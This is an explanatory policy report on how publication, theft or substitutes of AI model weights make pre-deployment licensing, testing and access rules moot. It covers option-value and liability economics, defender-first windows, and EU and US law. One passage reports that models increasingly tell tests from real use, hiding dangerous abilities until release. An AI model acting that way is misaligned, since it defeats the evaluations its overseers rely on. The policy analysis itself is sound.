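# Irreversible AI events that make pre-deployment rules moot

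## What pre-deployment rules control, and when they stop applying

A pre-deployment rule is a legal duty that an AI developer must meet before releasing a model, such as obtaining a licence, passing a safety test or restricting who gets access. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Britain has no such statute. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, gets access to them before release only when developers cooperate. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counted ten gaps in the British arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment and insufficient safeguards for irreversible release.

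A pre-deployment rule works only while someone within the regulator's reach has sole control of the model, so that an order to hold it back would be effective. That can end irreversibly if the developer publishes the model, a thief copies it, or somebody else builds one just as good. The rule stays in force after such an event, but it applies to fewer cases, and sometimes to none.

### Weights, hosting and downloading

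A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights, and for the leading models it costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the training data or the developer's help.

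Developers offer models in two main ways. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer or a provider runs, and users send requests to those servers. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them and change them. Some hosts also let customers train a model further, which is known as fine-tuning, and some publishers release the training code and data along with the weights. For a regulator, the important change comes when the weights are downloaded, because requests no longer have to pass through a machine that an identifiable company operates.

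Shevlane (2022) explains in *Structured Access* that developers lose control of a model when they publish it because a model is information as well as a tool. A host can let people use the tool in limited ways and keep the information. A publisher hands over the information, which recipients can easily pass on and the publisher cannot take back. There is also no safe amount of information to hand over. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users either could not run it or found replacement code online and could use the full chatbot.

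### Licensing, testing and access limits

Pre-deployment rules fall into three types, which often overlap. Licensing rules require a developer to get a regulator's permission before releasing a model. Testing rules require the developer or an outside body to measure specified dangers first, and the results determine whether the model may be released. Access rules restrict use of the model to certain groups, such as vetted security firms or citizens of one country.

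Licensing, pre-deployment testing and access limits all depend on custody, meaning exclusive possession of the weights by parties that a regulator can identify and bind. Regulators enforce licensing by refusing a license, which works only on someone who has not yet released the model. Testers can still examine a published model, as AISI does, but a bad result can no longer affect the decision to release it. An access limit works only if users have to go through someone who can refuse them.

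A model can be in custody even if twenty approved laboratories each have a copy, as long as none of them passes it on. This arrangement is fragile, for the reason Shevlane gives. The regulator also needs authority over whoever holds the weights. It cannot bind a company in a country beyond its reach, even if that company guards its weights perfectly.

Companies that prefer to keep their models closed point out this dependence on custody, but so do researchers writing for an open-weight developer. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for the safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its strongest models. They reviewed an earlier framework, which Concordia AI had helped to write, for measures that fail once weights are public. For models of intermediate risk, that framework had relied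 on identity checks, filters on the hosted interface's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model is in use. They conclude that all three require a developer who controls the interface between user and model.

A government can restrict access to a model while its developer still has custody of the weights, as the US did in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from giving any foreign national access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, so it switched both models off for everyone. It announced this on 12 June, the day the order arrived, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.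 The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order was blunt, and Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, but it took effect within hours and the government could undo it. If the weights had already been on a public website, no company could have carried out the order.

### The powers that custody gives

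AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) lists four things that a developer can do if it hosts a model but not if it publishes the weights: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses emerge, control who has access, and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives a longer list and notes that after a download, the developer loses each of these abilities only "with respect to that copy", while its own service is unaffected.

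| Power | While custody lasts | Once an uncontrolled copy exists |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring use | The host can log requests, notice patterns of abuse and trace them to an account. | The host sees its own customers and nothing that anyone does with the copy. |
| Updating safeguards | One change on the server reaches every user. | Whoever runs the copy can ignore the change and strip out the older safeguards too. |
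| Limiting or banning users | The host can check identities, cap usage and close accounts. | A ban holds only against people who cannot get at the copy. |
| Withdrawing the model | The host can switch the model off for everyone. | The host can close its own service, and the copy keeps running. |

The first uncontrolled copy therefore ends the power to withdraw the model and narrows the other three powers. How much it narrows them depends on where the copy is. A banned customer can immediately download a copy from a public website, but has no access to one held in a foreign intelligence agency's data centre.

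Withdrawal is probably the worst of the four to lose, because a test before release is a forecast and can be wrong. Shevlane notes that a technology's effects are hard to predict and may depend on things that change later, such as what other tools people can combine it with. Testing has also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. A regulator can correct that error in a hosted model but not in an open-weight one, so the test of an open-weight model has to be right the first time. If an open-weight model turns out after release to be unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues can recommend only that others, such as the platforms that distribute models, respond.

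### Publication, theft and substitutes

Publishing a model's weights is the most visible way to lose custody of them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then use the model, though Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. One skilled team can, however, remove the safeguards and upload the result for everybody else. Regulators will normally know of the release, since the publisher wants people to notice it, but they will not know who has taken copies or for what purpose. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can reverse some of the damage by deleting the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A determined person will look for a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. Licence terms do not restore control either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan,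 Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says that open weights come with "no undo button" and that licence terms are hard to enforce.

Theft, or exfiltration, is the unauthorised copying of weights out of the systems that hold them. It gives the capability to the thief and to anyone the thief sells or gives the weights to. Regulators may learn of this late or never, because the developer still has its own copy and nothing is missing. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That is weak evidence that none had happened, since a competent thief would leave no public record. Police who caught a criminal quickly might recover the files, though they would struggle to prove that no other copy existed, and they could not expect to recover files from a foreign state. A stolen model can also be more dangerous than a published one of equal ability.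 A developer who plans to publish a model can remove hazardous material from the training data, which Tse and colleagues rate among the most durable protections available, whereas one who plans to host it may rely heavily on server-side protections that are not copied with the weights.

A capability can also spread through substitutes, without any change in who holds the original model. Another developer reaches a similar capability through independent work or distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). If that developer publishes its model, everyone has access to the capability. Regulators will know about a substitute that is on sale or open to download, but they may not know about one that a laboratory keeps for itself. AISI's comparison put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading hosted ones in cyber capability, so a substitute could appear within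 months. There is nothing to retrieve, and the second developer may have broken no law. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considered too dangerous to release openly.

### How far mootness reaches

Courts call a dispute moot when no ruling could still affect the parties. Similarly, a pre-deployment rule is moot for a given model or capability when the rule is still in force but has nothing left to control. People who say that open weights have made AI regulation pointless usually conflate three claims of very different strength.

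The narrowest case concerns one model. Once a model's weights are public, a rule against releasing that model is moot almost by definition. The developer's next model is still on the developer's servers, and the same testing rule still fully applies to it.

A broader claim is that once several downloadable models have a certain capability, keeping another model with that capability private adds little protection. The harm that a release adds to what people could already do is usually called marginal risk, and Tse and colleagues accept that it is minimal where a model only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere. How far this makes a rule moot depends on how well the available models can replace the restricted one for a particular purpose. A model that matches a restricted one at writing malware may be far behind it in biology.

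The broadest claim is that a whole class of rules, such as all testing before release, has become moot. That would be true only if no future model worth testing were in anyone's custody when the test was due. No single leak or publication causes this. AISI has tracked cyber capabilities since 2023, and the most capable models in its evaluations have consistently had private weights. As long as that pattern holds, the newest capabilities will first appear in models that are in someone's custody, where a rule can apply to them.

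The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms develop most of the advanced models, outside British jurisdiction. A British testing law might therefore bind few developers from the start. No irreversible event would have caused this limit on the law's reach, and an international agreement could fix it.

### One testing rule, three cases

Suppose a law forbids the release of any model until it passes a cyber-attack test. AISI has built something that would serve, a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would occupy a human expert for roughly 20 hours. Let the law say that a model able to complete the attack on its own fails. (The network has no active defenders, so a failure would be a warning and not proof that the model could break into a well-guarded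 company.)

If a model fails the required test after its developer has published the weights, a pre-deployment rule can no longer prevent the release. The regulator can still punish an unlawful release, which may make the next developer more careful. Companies also learn from the result what attackers can now do, and the developer's next model must still be tested.

The situation is less clear if the published model had passed. Toh and Jain stress that a test examines one version of a model, while the public soon has many, some altered to remove the safeguards. Even for an unaltered model, a pass may mean little if the model passed by refusing the tasks. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's shorter cyber tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times. Tse and colleagues want developers to tamper with their own models before release and test the result. That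 would make the rule much better for future models but would not help with the one already released.

Suppose that a model fails its pre-release safety tests, its developer keeps it private, and a foreign state secretly steals the weights. The rule still prevented release, which is all it governs. Preventing theft requires security rules, and the committee in London accordingly lists controls on training, internal use and containment as a separate gap from safety evidence before release. The ban on release also keeps most of its value, because criminal gangs, hobbyists and every other government still lack the model. A regulator who discovered the theft would therefore have good reason to keep enforcing the ban. However, the ban can no longer deny the capability to that one state, and it might even do some harm if it kept the model from the people defending the networks that the state was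 attacking. This is a reason to include an exception for selected defenders in such a rule.

In the last case, a foreign laboratory publishes a model that would have failed the pre-deployment test, while a domestic developer is holding back one with the same score. The regulator can forbid domestic firms to host or sell the foreign model, but cannot stop people from downloading it abroad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a matter of shared international interest because the risks cross borders once the weights are out. Holding back the domestic model now denies attackers little, and the open-weight model may also be cheaper for them to run. At advertised prices, AISI put a full-length run on its simulated networks at about $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, against $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, the older hosted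 model that got equally far on "The Last Ones".

The rule is close to moot for that level of capability, and the regulator will feel pressure to raise the pass mark to a harder network. That would make the rule effective again for stronger models. But if the regulator does this every time a substitute appears, the pass mark will come to depend on what is already available, regardless of the danger. Bengio and colleagues warn that successive releases can together add a great deal of risk, even when the risk added by each one seems acceptable.

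## Economic models of acting before an irreversible step

Economists developed a theory of irreversible choices mostly by thinking about wild land. An owner who floods a valley for a dam cannot get the valley back, so waiting a year keeps both choices open. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis undervalues leaving the valley alone if its owner will know more next year. Economists call the omitted value option value, or sometimes quasi-option value. A developer who hosts a model without publishing its weights has this option too, since it can still publish them later.

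### Option value

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) restates the theory with one tract of land and two periods. The owner either develops the land now, which is permanent, or preserves it and decides again in the second period. The owner knows what each choice is worth in the first period, but its value in the second depends on facts nobody knows yet, such as whether a plant growing there has any use.

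An owner who expects to learn nothing can only compare averages. Preserving the land now is then worth its first-period benefit plus the larger of the two average benefits in the second period. An owner who expects to learn the facts in time can develop if they favour development and preserve if they do not, and so gets the average of whichever benefit turns out larger. Option value is the difference:

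option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Here P and D are the second-period benefits of preserving and developing, and E is the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The difference cannot be negative, because someone who chooses after learning the facts does at least as well on average as someone who has to choose beforehand. It counts only in favour of preserving, because an owner who has developed the land cannot use what they learn. It does not depend on the owner disliking risk.

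Fisher and Hanemann illustrate option value with a wild relative of corn that researchers found in the Mexican mountains and hoped to breed into a perennial crop. Using partly invented numbers, they put the expected future benefits at $3.1 billion for developing the land and $0.76 billion for preserving it. The option value was still $0.33 billion, so immediate development made sense only if its first-period benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount.

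Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proved that the value of delaying an irreversible environmental decision to learn more is formally the same as the value of a firm's right to postpone building a factory. In both cases, waiting is valuable only because the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. A regulator who holds back a model without studying anything delays the model's benefits and gains no option value.

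### A worked example

In a hypothetical case with two periods, publishing a model's weights yields benefits of 10 per period. Hosting the model yields 6, because fewer people can use it and they cannot adapt it freely. The model has a 20% chance of proving dangerous after the first period. If it does, and the capability is still in circulation, it causes harm of 60 in the second period.

Publishing is worth 10 + 10 − (0.2 × 60), or 8. Hosting is worth 6 + (0.8 × 6), or 10.8. It is worth 6 in the first period and another 6 in the second if the model is safe, which has probability 0.8. If the model is dangerous, the developer withdraws it and hosting is worth nothing in the second period.

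Hosting's advantage comes entirely from learning. If the developer learned nothing after the first period, hosting for a second would bring a benefit of 6 and an expected harm of 12, so the developer would do better to switch the model off. Hosting would then be worth only 6 in total, and publishing would be better. The option value of hosting is therefore 10.8 minus 6, or 4.8.

If the developer sometimes misses a danger but never raises a false alarm, hosting beats publishing only if the developer would catch at least about three in four dangerous models. If the probability of danger is below about 0.15, publishing is better even with perfect detection.

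All this assumes that withdrawing the model removes the capability. Suppose instead that a dangerous capability still circulates in the second period with probability *s* because someone else has published a substitute. Hosting then has an expected harm of 0.2 × 60 × *s*, or 12*s*, however quickly the developer reacts. The table also includes a mixed policy, in which the developer hosts the model for one period and publishes it only if it proves safe.

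| Policy | Value with no substitute | Value with a substitute of probability *s* | Beats publishing at once if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 8 | 8 | – |
| Host for both periods, withdraw if dangerous | 10.8 | 10.8 − 12*s* | *s* is below about 0.23 |
| Host for one period, publish if safe | 14 | 14 − 12*s* | *s* is below 0.50 |

A fairly small chance of a substitute therefore cancels the advantage of permanent hosting, even though the model is just as dangerous as before. If a period is a year and substitutes arrive at a constant rate, a chance of 0.23 corresponds to an average wait of nearly four years. AISI estimates a much shorter lag, with open-weight models trailing by four to seven months in cyber capability. Hosting still provides that delay, and an example with shorter periods would include its benefit.

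### Learning by using the model

Fisher and Hanemann make an assumption they call very important, that what the owner learns does not depend on whether the owner develops the land. This is reasonable for a wild plant, which researchers can study without developing the land where it grows. It is less reasonable for AI, because some harms may appear only when many people use a model. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, finds that if regulators learn about harms only from real use, this generally favours adopting AI faster, so that the harms surface sooner.

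That is a good argument against keeping a model in the laboratory but a weaker one for publishing the weights, because hosting also puts the model into real use, and Gans finds the case for speed stronger when adoption is reversible. A host can also let users in slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, conclude that gradual adoption is best when society learns about the risks over time. A developer cannot publish weights to a few more people each month and keep control of them. Hosting cannot reveal how people would behave with nobody watching, such as what they would build by fine-tuning the model in private.

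Economists also disagree about how far the 1974 result extends. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains that it holds for all-or-nothing choices and for benefits that grow in proportion to the size of the step. Earlier authors had found that it often fails for choices of degree, but Narain and colleagues argue that the true exceptions are special cases and probably not important in practice. Publishing a particular set of weights is close to all-or-nothing, so the original result covers it. The dispute matters more to a regulator deciding how capable a published model may be, which is a choice of degree.

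Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its manual on cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government that delays climate policy, which avoids spending money it could not recover but lets the planet warm in the meantime. Likewise, if a hospital waits for a defensive tool, an attacker may steal its patients' records, and releasing the tool later will not make them private again. The chapter also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the ordinary benefits correctly. The result of the worked example also depends on the ordinary benefits. If hosting yields 4 a period instead of 6, it is worth 7.2, and publishing is again the better choice.

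### Regulation before harm and liability after it

A government can regulate a dangerous activity in advance or make those responsible pay for the damage afterward. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; journal version 1984), Shavell identifies four factors that determine which works better: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

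One argument for using liability rather than regulation in AI is that a developer usually knows its own model better than a regulator does, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to use that knowledge. Liability is probably also cheaper to run, because courts act only when something has gone wrong, whereas a licensing office has to examine safe models as well as dangerous ones. But developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, or may never be sued for it. Both possibilities favour regulation, and strongly so for published weights.

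Suppose someone with assets worth 5 uses a downloaded model to do harm of 60, and has a one in ten chance of being identified. They can expect to pay 0.5, which is less than one per cent of the harm. Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, finds that liability weakens as injurers become more likely to escape suit, and proposes keeping full liability and adding a tax to make up the shortfall. A tax on anonymous users would face the same problem, so with published weights it would have to fall on the publisher.

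A publisher is at least easy to find. Suppose the law makes it liable for whatever users do with its model, and suppose it collects all the benefits in the worked example. A publisher that could cover the full loss of 60 would choose to host, because hosting is worth 10.8 to it and publishing only 8. But a publisher with assets of 20 can lose at most 20 if the model proves dangerous, so its expected loss is 4 instead of 12. Publishing is then worth 16 to it, and it publishes. Any publisher that could cover less than 46 of the loss would do the same. Insurance does not solve this on its own, since a firm has little reason to buy cover for losses it would never have to pay.

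No company could pay for the harm from a pandemic, so when harms are that large, every company is in the position of the poor publisher. Shavell's conditions therefore favour rules before release for published models that might do very great harm, and leave more room for liability where harms are modest or the model is hosted. A host has a known address and can often tell a court which customer did the damage.

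Liability keeps some force after the weights are released, because a court can still order the publisher to pay. But heavy liability can discourage useful work. Gans (2024), in a working version of the paper on learning, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that implant patenting fell by 35 per cent after a potential extension of product liability.

### When publication helps attackers more

The worked example treats the harm from a circulating capability as a fixed amount, no matter who has it. But a published model also reaches people who defend against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) explains what determines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more.

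How much an attacker gains from a publication depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can understand and use it. A strong intelligence agency gains little because it could probably have done the work itself, and a complete novice gains little because they cannot use the result. Attackers gain most when they have enough skill to apply a result but not enough to have produced it.

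Defenders face the same questions, but a countermeasure must also exist and reach everyone who needs it. Software vendors can often write a patch and send it to their customers, so computer security researchers have long tended to favour disclosure. Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers cannot assume the same balance between attack and defence. A convincing fake voice, for example, exploits people's trust in what they hear, which no vendor can fix with a patch.

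The framework lists factors but gives no way to add them up. It does show why two well-informed people can disagree about the same release if one is thinking of software and the other of biology.

### Whom a restriction delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) quantifies two of these factors, whether attackers would get the capability anyway and how fast defenders can deploy a fix. Its economic model compares four policies: controlled access; a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the AI model before everyone else; immediate publication with safeguards; and immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

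Three groups respond to the policy. If a developer withholds its model, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for substitutes. Defenders can too, though many are small organisations with fewer ways to get a substitute. Opportunistic attackers do not look for substitutes, but their numbers grow when a capable model is free to download.

Each of the two searching groups finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. If there are several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation and a foreign release, their rates add. In the baseline, Commey sets λ at 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. All the model's values, including these, are illustrative assumptions.

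The model counts later years for less, using a discount rate ρ. Under restriction, the expected discounted time that a group spends with the capability is

λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This rises with λ, so a restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey calls this access inversion. The inversion is small at the baseline ρ of 0.35, where adversaries get about 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders 1.90, out of a possible 2.86.

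A policymaker may prefer to ask who gains most from publication by a certain date. If the capability is worth *q* to a group, publication adds *q* × e^(−λt) to what the group could otherwise expect to have after *t* years. With equal *q* and the baseline rates, publication adds 0.39*q* for adversaries and 0.50*q* for defenders after one year. Opportunistic attackers gain nearly all of *q* because they would otherwise have almost no chance of getting a substitute. This is the main reason access inversion does not by itself justify publishing.

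The ordering reverses with rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, where publication adds about 3.7 times as much to adversaries as it does to defenders. Even when adversaries search faster than defenders, they can gain more from publication if the capability is much more useful for attack than for defence.

### The threshold for open release

As adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, controlled access achieves less against them, while open release is worth the same as before. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in a straight line with adversaries' capability, Commey derives the rate at which the two policies are equally good:

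λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

The break-even probability θ is a ratio. The numerator is how much worse open release would be than control if adversaries could never obtain a substitute. The denominator is the total discounted harm that adversaries would do if they had the capability from the start. In the worked example, these are 2.8 and 12, so θ is 0.23.

If θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.35, the threshold rate is 0.35 per year, and open release is better once sophisticated adversaries wait less than 2.9 years on average for substitutes. If θ is 0.9, the average wait must be under four months. There may also be no threshold. If opportunistic misuse or the irreversible loss is bad enough, θ is 1 or more, and control is better however quickly sophisticated adversaries get substitutes. If open release brings large enough benefits, it is better however long they wait. Defenders who help one another, for instance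 by fixing software that many organisations share, generally lower the threshold.

If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute for a model, Commey finds that controlling the model is justified only if this prevents enough misuse by others, or a large enough permanent loss, to outweigh the lost benefit of defenders using it.

These comparisons are from society's point of view, and a developer's interests may differ. It can profit from restricting access by selling subscriptions, even when the restriction protects nobody. It can also profit from publication by undercutting a competitor's product, while others suffer the harm from misuse. Shavell's limits on liability apply here, because a developer that could never pay for the harm has little financial reason to consider it.

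### Defender-first windows

A defender-first window works only if the chosen defenders have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Having access to the model is not enough. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

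The fraction at the front is the probability that defenders win a race with no time limit. The part in brackets is the probability that somebody finishes before the window closes.

If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then succeeds with probability 0.11, and an endless one would not raise this above one in nine. Doubling the defenders' speed would raise the probability to 0.20. With Commey's baseline rates of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year window succeeds with probability 0.70 and an endless one with probability 0.72. In both cases, a one-year window provides almost all the benefit of an endless one, so spending on faster patching would do more good than spending on a longer window.

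The 0.70 is the chance that one representative deployment finishes in time. It does not mean that 70 per cent of networks are safe, since organisations outside the chosen group may have no protection. The formula also leaves out the possibility that fixes fail or that recipients leak the model. A developer that admits more defenders covers more networks but gives thieves more places to steal the model from.

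Computer security has an older version of the same problem. Commey cites work by Arora, Telang and Xu on how long to wait before disclosing a software flaw, so that the vendor has time to write a patch. In that setting only the vendor has to produce the fix, whereas a defender-first window for an AI model may involve thousands of organisations. Commey notes that without records of when those organisations deployed protection, nobody can tell whether the window gave defenders a head start or was just privileged access that protected no one.

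### What the 2,048 cases show

At the baseline values, the best policy was a defender-first window of 1.72 years. It scored −1.07 on Commey's social welfare scale, just ahead of immediate publication with safeguards at −1.11. Controlled access scored −1.46 and minimally restricted publication −1.96. The length of the window means little, because the model capped it at two years and the optimum was close to that limit.

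Commey then varied thirteen inputs together and found the best policy for each of 2,048 combinations spread evenly across chosen ranges. Publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted publication in 6.8 per cent.

The 44 per cent is the share of points, within ranges Commey chose, at which publication with safeguards won. It is not the probability that publication with safeguards is the right policy, because nobody has shown that every point is equally likely to describe the world. The percentages also depend on the ranges. Controlled access won 7.7 per cent of the points when Commey narrowed the ranges and 32.3 per cent when he widened them, almost level with the 33.4 per cent for publication with safeguards.

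Controlled access came out best in 25.3 per cent of cases in the slowest quarter of the range for adversary substitution and 12.9 per cent in the fastest. Its share rose from 2.5 per cent in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse to 38.2 per cent in the highest. The number of ordinary criminals whom a release would equip therefore made more difference here than the speed of substitution, which is the subject of the familiar argument that foreign states will get the capability anyway.

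### Testing the assumptions

Commey assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently, but a public release often supplies both on the same day. If the baseline rates hold but 0.60 of each comes from such releases, adversaries get a substitute first in 33 per cent of cases, compared with 58 per cent if the groups search independently. Each group still has the capability for the same average time, so access inversion still occurs, but adversaries spend less time as its only holders. Because a wide gap between attackers and defenders is disproportionately harmful in the full model, assuming independence makes controlled access look worse than it should.

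The model also leaves out partial access, since each group has either an adequate substitute or none. Real substitutes are often good at one task and poor at another, as in Commey's example of a model that can find software flaws but cannot carry out an intrusion by itself. Access also depends on hardware. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 specialised chips for it, which a ministry could arrange more easily than a village clinic. When Commey added a delay between publication and effective use, immediate publication with safeguards beat the defender-first window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

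The most serious limitation is that the user has to tell the model how bad an irreversible loss would be. The baseline assigns a one-off loss of 0.38 to publication with safeguards, because nobody can recall the weights, and no such loss to controlled access. Raising the 0.38 to about 0.73, with everything else at baseline, would put controlled access ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. This loss is never above 0.65 in the main set of 2,048 cases, so someone who fears a catastrophe from published weights could reasonably say that the set leaves out the cases that worry them.

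Commey's model also omits option value, for a related reason: the developer commits to a policy at the start and never changes course after discovering that the AI is dangerous. Anyone who expects to learn something important after release has to estimate the value of being able to withdraw the AI and include it in the one-off cost by hand. The model also omits the option to cancel a release during a defender-first window. In the model, the window always ends in publication, but a real developer could cancel if the chosen defenders found something alarming.

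## What the laws say about released and stolen models

The option to withdraw a model is useful only if someone has the legal power to order a withdrawal and the developer can carry it out. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written a good deal about the legal power but very little about whether developers can comply. Most of the duties they have created apply to the developer before or at release, and hardly any apply to a person who merely holds a copy.

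The four most important texts are the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (usually called SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, and the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The first three identify the most powerful models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

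| Text | Trigger | Main duties | Remedy | Binding from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | A model on the EU market is among the most capable, which the law presumes above 10^25 operations | Test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, keep it secure | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; requests to restrict, withdraw or recall | 2 August 2025, with Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
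| California SB 53 | A developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties need revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | Much the same, with 72 hours to report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
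| US executive order | The National Security Agency designates a model after classified cyber tests | None; developers may offer the government early access | None | Binds no developer |

The state laws may not last in their current form. A bipartisan draft bill that circulated in Congress in June 2026 would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

### Open weights under the EU AI Act

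Under European law, offering a model for download counts as putting it on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list direct downloads alongside hosted interfaces and physical copies. The rules apply to developers wherever they are based.

The Act's exemption for open-source models is narrow. Article 53 excuses their publishers from drawing up technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and under Recital 104 an open licence is not a sufficient reason to waive the duties on those models. A developer that publishes the weights of a very capable model therefore has the same duties to test it and reduce its risks as one that hosts it.

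Timing weakens this equality. Developers can show compliance by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and other experts drafted. Signatories promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and to give the Commission's AI Office a safety report by the day the model goes on the market. The office can allow another 15 working days if it gets an interim report. A regulator can still act if it finds the report on a hosted model unsatisfactory, but it may not read the full report on an open-weight model until thousands of people have downloaded the model.

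### When the duty to guard weights ends

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and Recital 115 lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers to consider. Under the Code, a signatory must protect a model until its weights are publicly available for download or the signatory has securely deleted them.

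The clause does not specify who must make the weights available. Read literally, the developer's duty ends if a thief posts them on a public website, just as it would if the developer released them. The duty continues if the thief keeps them private, which makes sense because the developer's copy is still worth protecting from other thieves.

The Code also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model. This follows the marginal-risk argument, since few people will steal a model when a better one is free. But the Code does not explain how to compare two models that are each better at something. A hosted model might be worse than the best open-weight model at programming but better at virology, and a developer who read the exemption broadly could stop protecting it. The Code's instruction to interpret every commitment in light of its purpose,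 to reduce systemic risk, counts against that reading. More models also become exempt whenever someone publishes a stronger downloadable model, without any regulator deciding that the newly exempt models would be safe if stolen.

### What recall could mean for a download

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. The amendments that the EU adopted in July 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, did not change this wording.

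Article 3 defines recall and withdrawal for AI systems but not for the models inside them. If those definitions apply to models by analogy, withdrawal means stopping a model in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall means any measure that aims to get a model returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled.

A host can recall a model by switching it off, but a publisher of model weights would struggle to get copies returned, taken out of service or disabled. Returning a file achieves nothing if the sender keeps another copy, taking it out of service requires knowing who runs it, and disabling it requires a remote switch that ordinary weights do not have. The definition also covers only products made available to "deployers", which the Act defines to exclude people using AI for personal, non-professional activities, so a recall would not legally cover a hobbyist with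 a copy at home.

The definition of a recall depends on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds. A publisher could therefore probably comply by deleting the files from its own pages, asking other sites to do the same and telling its known business customers to stop using them. That would slow new downloads and warn European companies. In practice, recalling open weights would mean ending the official supply.

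The Act slows the process further by letting the AI Office first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer and accept binding promises instead. This is sensible for a hosted model, which the developer can restrict in the meantime, but people keep copying published weights while the dialogue goes on.

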